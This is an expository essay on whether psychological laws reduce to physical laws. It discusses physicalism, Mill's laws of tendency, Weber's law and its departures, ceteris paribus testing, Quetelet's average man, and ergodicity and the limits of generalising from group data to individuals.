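# Can psychological laws be reduced to physical laws? Tendencies, averages and mechanisms in the explanation of behaviour

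## What is being asked when we ask whether psychology reduces to physics?

Psychologists state generalisations about how people perceive, remember, choose and act. Physicists state laws about matter and energy, which hold inside the human body as they do everywhere else. Reducing psychology to physics would mean deriving the psychologists' generalisations from the physicists' laws, together with any statements needed to link the two vocabularies. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers were optimistic about such derivations across the sciences. Few now expect a general unification of that kind soon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, though many of the doubters still think that every mental event is a physical one.

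People who want something, and believe that some act will get it for them, tend to do the act. Everyone relies on this generalisation, though hardly anyone states it. Ann wants coffee, believes that the café over the road sells it, and crosses the road. She might not cross if she wanted to save the money more, if her phone rang, or if she sprained her ankle at the kerb, but nobody takes such cases to refute the generalisation. By contrast, the law of conservation of electric charge says that the total charge of an isolated system never changes. One well-confirmed case of charge vanishing would be a crisis in physics, and no physicist would dismiss it by saying that charge is usually conserved.

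Both statements are generalisations about a whole class of cases. A law is a generalisation that does not hold by accident. If every coin in a jar happens to be copper, that gives no reason to think the next coin added will be copper too, whereas the law that copper conducts electricity applies even to copper coins nobody has minted yet. A strict law has no exceptions and needs no clause such as "other things being equal", but it can still be about chances. An atom of carbon-14 has an even chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, and if that chance is the same for every such atom, the law is strict, even though nobody can use it to predict when a given atom will decay. Philosophers dispute whether the generalisation about wanting and believing is a law at all.

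Philosophers call any science other than fundamental physics a special science, so psychology is one, as are chemistry, geology and economics. Some laws of the special sciences do reduce to more basic ones, and Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example from cooking. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. We can derive this law from chemistry if we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and add enough about how these substances combine. The derivation needs these identifications as much as it needs the chemistry. Someone who knew all of chemistry, but not which chemical condition makes things taste sour, could not have derived the cooks' law, or would not have recognised it if they had.

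### What physicalism leaves open

Physicalism is the view that everything there is, minds included, either is physical or depends wholly on the physical. On this view, Ann's wish for coffee is not something extra beyond her body and its surroundings. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians, brought the word into philosophy in the 1930s. Later writers often attribute to them the thesis that every statement means the same as some statement in physical terms, which is a claim about language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains, philosophers today use the word for a claim about the world instead, and they disagree about exactly which claim.

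One candidate is supervenience. Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a picture made only of dots and gaps. Two such pictures could not differ in symmetry or clutter without differing somewhere in their dots. If the mental supervenes on the physical in this way, a world that matched ours in every physical respect would contain an Ann who wants coffee. Many philosophers think supervenience is too weak to capture physicalism, because someone could hold that mental properties are distinct from physical ones and yet necessarily tied to them.

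The other candidates are identities. Token identity is the claim that each particular mental event is some particular physical event, so Ann's wish at ten this morning would be a certain event in her nervous system. The American philosopher Fodor, whose 1974 essay "Special Sciences" shaped much of the later debate, called the general form of this claim token physicalism. Type identity is the claim that each *kind* of mental state is one kind of physical state. The textbook example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a class of slow nerve fibres. The physiology of pain is much more complicated, but philosophers keep the example because its form is clear.

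Type identity is a much stronger claim than token identity. Token identity is compatible with property dualism, the view that people are physical things with some non-physical properties. Type identity rules that view out, but it requires more than a physicalist has to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an American federal appeals court. The court's legal power over lower courts is hardly identical with any physical property, but a physicalist can still hold that the physical facts settle all the facts about the court.

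Physicalism does not by itself imply that psychology's laws follow from those of physics. The laws of physics are compatible with a universe that contains no people, or one whose inhabitants never act on what they want. So the generalisation about wanting and believing depends on how human beings happen to be built and brought up, as well as on physical law. A reductionist can reasonably add those facts to the premises, but she also has to state in physical terms which conditions count as wanting something. Supervenience guarantees that the physical facts settle whether someone wants something in each case, but not that all the cases share a physical feature that could be stated and used in a derivation. Similarly, the dots in Lewis's example settle whether a picture is cluttered, but cluttered pictures need not have any arrangement of dots in common.

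Type identity would supply the missing premise, which is why so much of the later argument depends on it. Supervenience leaves open more than whether psychology's laws reduce to physical laws. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* describes supervenience as the least that any physicalist must hold, and as neutral about what mental states are and even about whether there are any.

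If physics is complete in its own domain, it is puzzling that other sciences should have laws of their own. Fodor himself asked why this is so, and Loewer (2009) took his question as the title of a paper, *Why is there Anything Except Physics*. Loewer found Fodor wavering between a claim about what people can know and a claim about how the world is. He spelled out the second claim and judged it "immensely implausible". If he is right, psychology's independence from physics may reflect the limits of investigators more than the nature of minds.

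### Three questions

People who ask whether psychology reduces to physics may be asking whether mental events are physical events, whether psychological laws follow from physical laws, or whether a physical explanation can replace a psychological one. These questions can have different answers. Non-reductive physicalists, for instance, hold that every particular mental event is physical, but that psychological laws don't follow from physical laws because the kinds into which psychology sorts events don't correspond to any kinds in physics.

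It also matters whether the thing to explain is an event or a law. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, notes that reductionism often includes two theses, that physics can explain every single occurrence the special sciences can explain and that it can explain every law of those sciences. A physicist might explain why Ann crossed the road by tracing the particles in her body, and do the same for a million other people who went after something they wanted. She might still be unable to explain why people in general act on their wants, because nothing in her explanations need identify them as cases of the same thing.

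Replacement is in one respect nearly the opposite of derivation, because the old theory is given up instead of being derived from the new one. Physicians who once explained some mental illness by demon possession gave up the demons when they came to explain it by the nervous system. Chemists likewise gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, when they adopted the oxygen theory of combustion. The cooks' law, by contrast, was derived from chemistry, and cooks went on using it with better reason to trust it. Most reductionists about the mind have had this second kind of outcome in view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their position, if thoughts reduce to brain states and the brain states are real, then the thoughts are real too. In a milder kind of replacement, the psychological explanation stays true but anyone who has the physical one can do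 without it. A derivation might make that possible in principle but still hopeless in practice.

### Comte and Mill

The dispute over psychology's independence began well before anyone used the word "physicalism". The French philosopher Auguste Comte founded positivism, roughly the doctrine that science should look only for the laws of observable phenomena. In the work Harriet Martineau translated as *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte*, he ordered the natural sciences so that each rests on the main laws of those before it. His list runs from astronomy through physics, chemistry and physiology to social physics, his name for sociology, and does not include psychology.

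Psychologists of Comte's day claimed to find the laws of mind by introspection. Comte objected that the organ observing would also be the organ observed. A person would have to stop reasoning to observe their own reasoning, and then there would be nothing to observe. He added that in two thousand years introspection had not established one proposition that its own followers agreed on. He thought we could study only the organs on which thinking depends, which is work for anatomists and physiologists, or the exercise and results of thinking. His objection has some force against introspection but none against a psychologist who counts errors and times responses, and who seems to be studying results in Comte's sense.

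Comte did not go on to reduce physiology to physics. He called attempts to explain everything by a single law chimerical. The most promising candidate he knew was the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's suggestion that chemical reactions might be effects of gravitation between atoms. Comte thought that even if someone proved it, it would be so difficult to apply that chemistry would have to remain a separate science, and physiology would still not have been reduced. He also refused to make sociology an appendage of physiology, because social conditions modify how physiological laws operate, so sociologists need observations of their own. It is hard to see why a similar argument would not also justify keeping psychology separate from physiology.

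Mill defended psychology in Book VI, chapter 4 of *A System of Logic*, beginning with the physiologists' view. They held that when one thought seems to call up another, one state of the brain has produced another, each bringing its own state of consciousness with it, and the first thought has not produced the second. The regular sequences people notice among their thoughts would then be "derivative" uniformities, consequences of laws about the body, and the science of mind would be a branch of physiology.

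Mill conceded much of this. He thought it extremely probable that every mental state has a nervous state as its immediate cause, although nobody had proved it for anything but sensations. But he argued that this didn't change how to proceed. Mental states succeed one another in regular ways, which people can discover by observation and experiment. Nobody at the time could tell how the nervous states behind different thoughts differed. The only way to study the order of the nervous states was therefore to study the order of the thoughts they supposedly produced, so a physiologist who discarded psychology would lose the evidence he needed.

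Mill's examples were the laws of association. When a person has often had two impressions together, each comes to evoke the other, and greater intensity has the same effect as greater frequency. Someone who learned to swim in an indoor pool may think of it whenever she smells chlorine, and one near-drowning may create as strong a link as a hundred ordinary swims. We can discover these laws without knowing anything about nerves. Mill argued that even where the body clearly makes a difference, it often does so through the laws of mind. One person's nerves may make a pleasure more intense for her than for others, and she then desires it more strongly, as anyone would who had felt a pleasure of that intensity. He allowed that instincts were a harder case and probably depended directly on the brain.

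Mill had another argument, which depends less on ignorance of the brain. He thought complex feelings might arise from simple ones by a sort of mental chemistry. He argued that a chemist who knows the properties of oxygen and sulphur cannot deduce those of sulphuric acid without experiments on the acid. Psychologists would likewise have to study beliefs and desires directly, even if they knew which simpler states had generated them. But chemists can now calculate a good deal about such molecules from quantum mechanics, so in this example Mill's reason for always studying the compound separately largely reflected the state of chemistry in his time.

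So Mill left it open whether all mental events have physical causes, and he allowed that the laws of mind might turn out to follow from laws of the body. But he denied that physiology could take psychology's place, "for a long time at least, if not always". His main premise has weakened since, because neuroscientists can now tell many nervous states apart and can sometimes work out from a recording of the brain what a person is looking at. Anyone who holds that psychology is independent in principle now needs a better argument than that we cannot tell what is happening in the brain.

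One difficulty would remain however well anyone could read it. Mill's laws of association concern what ideas *tend* to do, and psychological generalisations have exceptions. A valid derivation never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so if "people do what they believe will get them what they want" fails for Ann, that statement, taken without qualification, cannot follow from strict laws and true descriptions of the circumstances. A similar statement might follow. Baking soda and cream of tartar, an acid, sit together in a tin of baking powder for months without bubbling, because the acid gives up its hydrogen ions only in water. Chemistry therefore yields a corrected version of the cooks' law that specifies water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hilary Putnam and Ernest Nagel among the philosophers who allowed reductions to correct older laws in this way, by approximation.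 A reductionist could also aim for a conclusion about most people, if she knew how often things like ringing phones and sprained ankles get in the way. Whether either result would count as deriving the psychologist's own law depends on what the psychologist meant by "tend to".

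## Do psychological laws state tendencies, averages or exact relations?

A psychologist who asserts that alcohol slows people's reactions could mean at least four different things, and different findings would refute them.

She may mean that most drivers take longer to brake after four drinks than when sober, or that drivers do so on average. This is an approximate generalisation, of the form "most As are B". A few drivers who brake just as fast after drinking don't refute it, but a large, fair sample in which most drivers braked just as fast would.

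She may instead mean that alcohol has a tendency to slow reactions. Whenever it is in the blood, it acts to slow them, and they are slower unless something counteracts it. This can be true even of a driver who brakes as quickly as usual, if she drank strong coffee with her brandy and would have braked more quickly on the coffee alone. It would count against the claim if drivers braked no later when nothing counteracted the alcohol, or if drivers who had coffee and brandy braked just as quickly as drivers who had only coffee.

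A tendency can exist without a matching approximate generalisation, and vice versa. If everyone in a town drank coffee with their brandy, most drinkers might brake on time even though the alcohol was slowing every one of them. Most people wearing slippers at eleven at night are asleep by two, although slippers contribute nothing to sleep. Ordinary talk of what "tends to" happen covers both tendencies and approximate generalisations, as did the talk of nineteenth-century economists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces to Mill the view that an economic law describes what would happen if no other cause interfered, and to John Elliott Cairnes the view that it describes what happens in normal conditions. Some philosophers now interpret "normally" as "with high probability", which turns the law into an approximate generalisation.

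The psychologist might also offer an equation, for example that average braking time rises by 20 milliseconds with each drink. This relates statistics, which are numbers that summarise many responses, such as averages, proportions and measures of spread. Its form is "in every condition *c*, the statistic has the value *f*(*c*)". The equation can be exact and still leave open how fast any one driver will brake on any one occasion, so only a discrepancy in the averages too large to put down to chance would refute it. An exact functional law has the form "for every case *x*, *y* = *f*(*x*)", so one well-measured exception would refute it. In this example, every driver's braking time would always have to equal her sober time plus 20 milliseconds a drink, which nobody believes.

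A reductionist would need different premises to derive each kind of claim. For the claim about most drivers, she would need to know how often things like coffee interfere. She could derive the tendency without knowing that, but she would need to explain what it means for a cause to contribute to an effect that doesn't occur.

### Mill on tides and character

Mill thought that the exact laws about people were laws of tendency. He compared the science of human nature with the study of the tides, which he placed between astronomy and meteorology. Astronomers could allow for everything that noticeably moved a planet. Meteorologists didn't doubt that rain follows from laws of heat and vapour, but they couldn't observe enough to predict it. Mill wrote that the pull of the sun and moon causes by far the greater part of the tides, and anyone who knows the theory can calculate that part for any coast.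 The shape of the sea bed, the shores and the wind also affect the height and time of the tide, but often nobody can measure or foresee these effects, so the predictions are only roughly right.

Mill thought that much of human conduct depends on causes common to all people, or to large groups of them, and only a little on each person's peculiarities. But everything that happens to a person has some influence on her character, so the minor causes are never the same in two people. Even a perfect science of character could not make definite predictions about individuals, because nobody would ever have all the data. Mill was much more confident about predicting the conduct of large groups.

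Mill classed everyday maxims about people as empirical laws rather than exact ones, meaning that they hold as far as anyone has observed but carry no assurance of holding further. One of his examples is that the old are cautious and the young impetuous. He thought old people are cautious because they have usually met more of life's dangers and have come to associate carelessness with suffering, not because of age itself. An old man who had met no more danger than most young men would be just as incautious. Maxims based on the English often fail for the French, and the French themselves had changed after most of a century of revolutions. Mill expected the supposed mental differences between men and women to disappear or alter greatly once women had equal freedom.

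Such maxims fail because they depend not only on causal laws but also on which causes happen to occur together, and Mill held that no law governs that. Long life and hard experience usually go together, but people in a sheltered society could live long without hard experience, and this would break no law of mind. A maxim's exceptions therefore don't show that the causal laws behind it are inexact. Mill compared such maxims to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. Kepler's law is only approximately true, because the planets pull one another off course, but Mill regarded as exact the law of gravitation that explains both the ellipses and the departures from them.

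He proposed a science of the formation of character, called ethology, to supply the laws behind the maxims. He argued that its laws would be exact, but only because they would "affirm tendencies, not facts". Bodily strength tends to make people courageous, having a stake in a question tends to bias people's judgement of it, and experience tends to make people wise. A strong coward is no exception to the first law, which can be universal because it doesn't imply that every strong person is brave.

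Mill saw no hope of finding these laws by experiment, because an experimenter would have to bring up children from infancy and record every impression they received. He proposed instead to deduce the laws of character from the laws of mind, such as the laws of association, and then check the results against the maxims. But by his own account hardly anyone had begun this work, so he had not deduced his three examples from the laws of mind. They look like maxims with "tends to" added. Strong people may often be brave only because others have seldom hurt them, in which case someone who was strong but often hurt would be no braver for being strong.

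### Weber's law

If any psychological law is exact, it should be one with an equation. In the nineteenth century the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber asked people to compare weights, and looked for the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference they could detect. Macmillan's *Psychophysics*, a textbook chapter, gives two of his results, 0.5 grams and 3 grams. Both were 1/30 of the lighter weight, so the lighter weights must have been 15 and 90 grams. Weber's law generalises this as Δ*I* = *kI*, where *I* is the magnitude of the stimulus, Δ*I* is the just noticeable difference and *k* is a constant called the Weber fraction. With a *k* of 1/30, someone holding 600 grams should need another 20 to notice any change. The fraction varies with the task. For the lengths of lines it was 1/100, so people could just tell 100 millimetres from 101.

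This apparently exact functional law relies on a statistical measure, the just noticeable difference. A person who compares the same two weights many times will sometimes pick the heavier one correctly and sometimes get it wrong. She is right more often as the difference grows, but at no point does she switch from guessing to certainty. The experimenter therefore has to choose a proportion of correct answers and call the difference that produces it just noticeable.

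Suppose the experimenter requires a person to pick the heavier weight 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and finds that she does so when comparing 90 grams with 93. If her errors follow the usual bell curve, she will be right about 91 per cent of the time when comparing 90 grams with 96. Another experimenter who had chosen 91 per cent would report a just noticeable difference of 6 grams and a Weber fraction of 1/15, and neither would have made a mistake. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* therefore gives the law in a more general form, Δ*I*(*p*) = *kI*, where *p* is the chosen probability of picking the greater stimulus. The law then implies that the same person will be right 75 per cent of the time with 15 grams and 15.5, and 91 per cent of the time with 15 and 16, but not which weight she will pick on any given trial.

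Weber's law relates statistics. The Weber fraction can also stand for the spread of a person's estimates divided by the size of what she is estimating, as *Measuring quantities using oscillators and pulse generators* explains. If she is estimating weights, doubling the weight doubles the spread, which is a fact about many estimates rather than any single one. An equation of this kind also doesn't specify what produces the responses. Gustav Fechner, who founded the study of how sensations depend on stimuli, thought Weber's law was about perception. Wilhelm Wundt thought it was about judgement, and recent researchers have tried to derive it from the workings of nerve cells.

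A law about probabilities can be strict, as the decay law for carbon-14 is. Weber's law is also about probabilities, but it isn't strict because the fraction isn't exactly constant. It stays roughly constant for sounds that mix a wide range of frequencies, but for pure tones it falls steadily as the tones get louder, so listeners discriminate loud tones better than the law predicts. *Tuning of Human Modulation Filters Is Carrier-Frequency Dependent* describes this pattern, which researchers call the near miss to Weber's law. According to *Weber's Law, the Magnitude Effect and Discrimination of Sugar Concentrations*, a power function with an exponent of about 0.9 fits such results better than Weber's law, which requires an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.9, making a tone ten times as intense makes the just noticeable difference only about eight times as large.

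Other results depart from the law in the opposite direction. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, lists several animals whose discrimination gets worse faster than the law predicts, including crickets and frogs judging loudness and bats judging the sweetness of sugar water. When people judge how long a tone lasts, the fraction can vary at both short and long durations. Fechner knew that the fraction is constant only over a limited range and proposed adding a constant, so that Δ*I* = *kI* + *c*. With a *k* of 1/30 and a *c* of 0.2 grams, the just noticeable difference is about 1/21 of a 15-gram weight but almost exactly 1/30 of a 900-gram one. The added constant improves the fit for faint stimuli but not for loud tones, where the fraction keeps falling.

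The near miss to Weber's law is clearest when people hear pure tones in quiet, and it is weaker or even absent in some studies that add a masking noise. This seems to count against treating the law as a tendency that other causes disturb, because removing disturbances ought to make a tendency clearer. A defender could reply that a loud tone excites a wider stretch of the inner ear than a soft one, which gives the listener extra information that the noise then hides. On that view, the spread of excitation is the disturbance. Other experiments can measure how far the excitation spreads, which makes this a respectable reply, much more so than saying that some unspecified cause must have disturbed the law.

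### Can anyone test a tendency?

If a strong man turns out to be a coward, a believer in Mill's law can always give the less respectable reply that something counteracted his strength, without saying what. A claim that its defenders can protect in this way seems to have no factual content. The philosophers of science John Earman and John Roberts complained in 1999 that there was no persuasive account of how evidence could count for or against laws that hold only when nothing interferes.

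Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, answers them with an invented rival to Newton's first law. Newton held that every body stays at rest or moves in a straight line at constant speed unless forces compel it to change. The rival law is that every body rotates unless forces compel it to change. We can test both laws even though we are unlikely ever to find a body free of all forces. A physicist can weaken the magnetic field around a charged object and see its motion come closer to a straight line, and no closer to a rotation. When she cannot change the interfering cause, she can sometimes calculate what would happen without it, such as how a comet would move if the sun had no mass.

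She can also predict how causes will combine. If a stream brings ten litres a minute into a reservoir and a drain takes out four, the reservoir should gain six litres a minute. If it doesn't, she was wrong about the stream, the drain or the way their effects combine. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill argued that a stream and a drain that exactly cancel each other still have their full effects, because the result is the same as if one had acted for half an hour and then the other. He used "composition of causes" for all cases in which the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

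Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach objected that Mill wasn't entitled to this. His official view was that a cause is simply what its effect regularly follows, but the level of that reservoir never rises. Christoph Schmidt-Petri defends Mill in Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens (2008), *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science*. He argues that Mill spoke of tendencies only where experience had already shown that causes acting together produce what they would have produced one after the other. Cartwright, who believes that tendencies are real features of things, replied that Schmidt-Petri was probably right about Mill. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, is closer to her own view. He holds that some hedged laws describe dispositions that are present whether or not anything interferes. If Schmidt-Petri's reading is correct, we should know how causes combine before we speak of their tendencies,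 and psychologists often don't know this.

Hüttemann doubts that strict laws of composition exist outside fundamental physics, though he thinks local rules for adding up contributions would be enough. Mill wavered on whether effects simply add up. He wrote that the effect of a set of social circumstances "amounts precisely to the sum" of their separate effects, but this is hard to reconcile with his mental chemistry, which he illustrated with seven colours that look white when they appear in quick succession. Gravity has the same tendency everywhere, but Mill warned in his chapter on the method of social science that a cause with a certain tendency in one nation may not have exactly the same tendency in another.

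Suppose 10 people in 100 help a stranger move house when he neither asks nor offers money, 50 help when he only asks, and 30 help when he only offers money. Asking adds 40 helpers and money adds 20, so if the effects add, 70 people should help when he does both. But suppose only 35 do, perhaps because the money makes a favour feel like badly paid work. Money then adds 20 helpers when he doesn't ask and removes 15 when he does. An experimenter who randomly assigned people to these four conditions could establish all this without knowing their other motives, but she could say only what money does in each condition, not whether it tends to make people help. With ten causes, each present or absent, she would have 1,024 conditions to test.

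Whether the effects of two causes add can depend on the scale used to measure them. If tiredness and alcohol each double a reaction time of 400 milliseconds, and together they raise it to 1,600, their effects add on a logarithmic scale but not in milliseconds. In mechanics, many other laws support the scale used in the rule for combining forces. Psychologists often have less reason to prefer one scale to another.

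Prediction can still be possible when causes interact, as it is with the tides. The shape of the Bay of Fundy, in Canada, multiplies the tide rather than adding a fixed amount to it, from under a metre in much of the open ocean to as much as 16 metres at the head of the bay. Tide tables for the bay are still reliable because the bay responds to the moon in nearly the same way every year, and people can learn the response from past records. A psychologist could learn one person's responses in the same way, but only as far as that person keeps responding as before, and Mill thought that everything that happens to people changes them.

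## What does an average over many people say about one person?

### Quetelet's average man

In the 1820s the French ministry of justice began publishing yearly statistics on crime, and the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed how little the figures changed from year to year. In each year from 1826 to 1829, between about 6,900 and 7,400 people stood trial for serious crimes, and the courts convicted 61 or 62 of every hundred. Quetelet wrote in 1835 that people pay the budget of prisons and scaffolds more regularly than they pay their taxes. He later found that the number of marriages in Belgium varied less from year to year than the number of deaths, even though people choose whether to marry.

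Quetelet summed up such figures in the "average man", an imaginary person with the average height and weight of his nation and its average propensity to crime. To estimate the propensity at a given age, he compared the number of people accused at that age with the number alive, and found that it peaked at about 25. He hoped for a "social physics", a phrase Comte had already used, in which the average man would serve the same purpose as the centre of gravity in the physics of bodies.

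Yearly totals can be this steady even if individuals are quite unpredictable. Suppose each of a million people has one chance in a thousand of committing a crime each year, and they act independently. The expected number of offenders is 1,000, and the total will fall between 940 and 1,060 in about 95 years out of 100, though nobody can tell who the offenders will be. This is why Mill could expect to predict the conduct of large groups but not of individuals. The total is steady only while people act more or less independently and their circumstances stay the same. A famine, for example, could raise everyone's chance of offending at once and push the total far above 1,060.

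The yearly number of offenders would be just as steady if half the people had no chance of offending and the other half had a one in 500 chance. It would be even steadier if the same thousand people offended every year. In both cases the average man has a one in a thousand propensity to offend, but no actual person does. So a steady total is not evidence that everyone has a slight inclination to crime.

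The French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that the average man might not be a possible man. If we average the sides of several right-angled triangles, the results usually don't form a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and of 5, 12 and 13 are both right-angled, but a triangle with their average sides of 4, 8 and 9 is not, because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81. Similarly, the averages of many people's heights, weights and limb lengths might not fit together in one possible body.

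An average can also be right when almost everyone is wrong. Visitors to an English livestock show in 1906 guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton calculated that their average guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly what the ox weighed. McManus, Young and Sweetman point out in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* (2023) that only one visitor guessed that number. Some guessed less than 1,000 pounds or more than 1,400, so it would be odd to report that people judged the ox's weight perfectly.

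### When a group can stand in for a person

Psychologists often measure many people once and then draw conclusions about what goes on in each of them. To see when this works, imagine a table of scores with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A process is ergodic if, given enough data, every row and every column has the same statistics, including the average, the spread and the correlations between variables. The term comes from thermodynamics, where physicists wanted to know when an average over many systems equals an average over one system's history.

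*Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) sets out two conditions that a process must meet to be ergodic. It must be homogeneous, meaning that the same statistics describe every person, and stationary, meaning that each person's statistics stay the same over time. If a hundred people each toss a fair coin every minute, the process meets both conditions, and heads make up about half of the tosses in any minute and about half of any person's tosses over time. If fifty of them have coins with two heads and fifty have coins with two tails, half of the tosses in any minute are still heads, but each person tosses only heads or only tails. That process is stationary but not homogeneous. If the coins are all alike and wear in the same way, making heads steadily more likely, the process is homogeneous but not stationary.

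The Dutch psychologist Peter Molenaar brought this idea into psychology in a 2004 manifesto. He argued that results about differences between people carry over to the processes within each person only if both conditions hold. People learn, develop and age, so their psychological processes are seldom stationary. They also differ from one another, so the processes are seldom homogeneous. He concluded that psychology as usually practised was incomplete, because it lacked "the scientific study of the individual". Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, illustrated the point with personality questionnaires, which usually sort the differences between people into five broad traits, or factors. When they analysed the repeated answers of single individuals, the number of factors varied from person to person.

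In typing, the relation between speed and errors across people is the reverse of the relation within one person. Experienced typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people, higher speed goes with fewer errors. But anyone who types faster than she usually does will make more errors. A beginner might make 6 errors per hundred words at 30 words a minute and 9 at 40, while an expert makes 1 at 80 and 2 at 90. An employer who wants few errors should therefore hire the faster typist and ask her to type more slowly than usual. Ellen Hamaker introduced this example in 2012, and most later writers on the subject have used it.

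A correlation calculated from one day's typing mixes the two relations. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, expresses it as a weighted sum of the correlation between people and the correlation within them. If lasting differences between typists account for 80 per cent of the variance in both speed and errors, the one-day correlation is 0.8 times the correlation between people plus 0.2 times the correlation within them. With a correlation of −0.6 between people and 0.5 within them, the one-day correlation is −0.38, which describes neither the differences between typists nor what happens when one of them speeds up.

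Sociologists call a related mistake the ecological fallacy. They usually credit William Robinson with identifying it in 1950, though *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) traces the idea back at least to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1939. Robinson found in the 1930 American census that states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, even though foreign-born people were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate. They tended to settle in states where most of the native-born could read.

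### What researchers found when they checked

Molenaar's argument shows that group results may not apply to individuals, but not how often or how badly they fail to. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tried to measure this using six data sets from earlier studies in the United States and the Netherlands. In one, 78 people, about half of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their moods four times a day for a month. Another contained recordings of heart rate and breathing-related changes in heart rhythm from 69 people. The other four contained reports of positive and negative feelings, including diaries kept by 535 Dutch volunteers.

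Fisher and colleagues arranged each data set as a table of people and occasions. For each occasion they selected, they calculated the correlation between two variables, such as worry and depressed mood, across all the people. Then they calculated it for each person across that person's occasions. This gave them one collection of group correlations and one of individual correlations for each of nine comparisons.

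They judged that the averages of the two collections agreed in four comparisons and disagreed in five. In one of the samples where they agreed, the correlation between positive and negative feelings averaged −0.50 for groups and −0.58 for individuals. For worry and depressed mood, the correlation averaged 0.71 for groups but only 0.40 for individuals, with individual values ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. Fear and avoidance were also less closely linked within people than across them, and some people showed no link. This could matter for treatment, because therapists who help patients stop avoiding what they fear expect the fear to lessen as a result.

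The individual correlations were also much more spread out than the group correlations in all nine comparisons. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was between 2.09 and 4 times as large, and nearly three times as large on average. If the spread is three times as large, a range that includes 99.7 per cent of the group correlations will include only about 68 per cent of the individual ones, even when both have the same average.

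Some of this spread must be chance, because a correlation based on a limited number of answers is never exact. But chance doesn't explain all of it. Each person in the month-long study gave about 130 sets of answers. If everyone's true correlation between worry and depressed mood had been 0.40, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.07, but Fisher and colleagues found 0.22. In two of the other samples people answered at most 60 times, so chance probably accounts for more of the spread there. Fisher and colleagues also report that average scores matched for 14 of 15 variables, but this is weak evidence of ergodicity, because averaging a table by rows gives the same overall result as averaging it by columns.

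Group results can still be informative when a process isn't ergodic. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried argue that researchers can often allow for the differences between people. If we compare only typists of equal skill, those typing faster will probably make more errors, just as each typist would if she sped up. How many differences researchers must allow for depends on the subject. In *Ergodic subspace analysis*, von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) regard cognitive abilities as an especially clear failure of ergodicity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but one person's good day on one test is a much less reliable sign that she will do better than usual on the others that day.

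In 2025, Hudson Golino, John Nesselroade and Alexander Christensen proposed a newer test, the ergodicity information index, which estimates how much information researchers lose when they describe everyone by a single network of connections between variables. They also look for groups of people whose individual networks are similar, so that a generalisation might hold within a group even if it fails for the population. Hamaker and Schuurman cite this work and that of Fisher and colleagues as evidence that people differ at least to some extent.

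Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, examined a year of articles in three leading journals of clinical, educational and cognitive psychology. They found that the "vast majority" contained statements applying group results to individuals without any test of whether this was justified. Such statements were most common in cognitive psychology, where researchers often make claims about how every mind works. They examined only how psychologists write, and some of the untested statements may well be true of nearly everyone.

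McManus and colleagues showed 244 researchers a typical conclusion about what "people" had judged in an experiment, and between 70 and 80 per cent took it to describe most of the participants. They then reanalysed the data behind claims in ten publications and counted how many participants had given the whole pattern of responses described in each claim. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, and was mostly between 20 and 40. They had looked for examples of this mismatch, so we can't infer from these figures how common it is.

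In one example from their own work, they had claimed that people think better of someone who helps a stranger than of someone who helps a cousin, but think worse of someone who helps a stranger *instead of* a cousin. About 51 per cent of participants made the first judgement and 55 per cent the second, but only about 30 per cent made both. A claim with several parts can be true on average but false of everyone. If half the participants show one effect strongly and the other not at all, and the rest do the reverse, both averages will show an effect but no participant will show both.

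Careless or inconsistent answers could also produce low figures like these. Suppose everyone really held both views about strangers and cousins, but a single pair of ratings revealed each view only 55 per cent of the time. About 30 per cent of participants would then show both, as McManus and colleagues found. They ran four more experiments to reduce such noise, for example by letting people read all the stories before judging any, and the share stayed between 17 and 27 per cent. But they accept that only many repeated judgements from each person could settle how many people hold both views. Their results cast more doubt on whether anyone had shown these claims to be true of most people than on whether they are true of most people.

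### Learning curves

Averaging can also create a pattern over time that no individual follows. Suppose each learner in a group scores 0 on a task until she suddenly gets it, and scores 1 from then on. On each trial, a learner who hasn't got it yet has a 0.2 chance of doing so. The chance that she still hasn't got it after *n* trials is 0.8ⁿ, so the average score of a large group will be 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 0.20 after one trial, 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten. The average follows a smooth curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off, although nobody has improved gradually.

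A different group could produce the same curve if every learner improved gradually, closing a fifth of the remaining gap on each trial. We could distinguish the groups by their individual scores. After five trials, everyone in the gradual group would score 0.67, while everyone in the sudden group would score 0 or 1.

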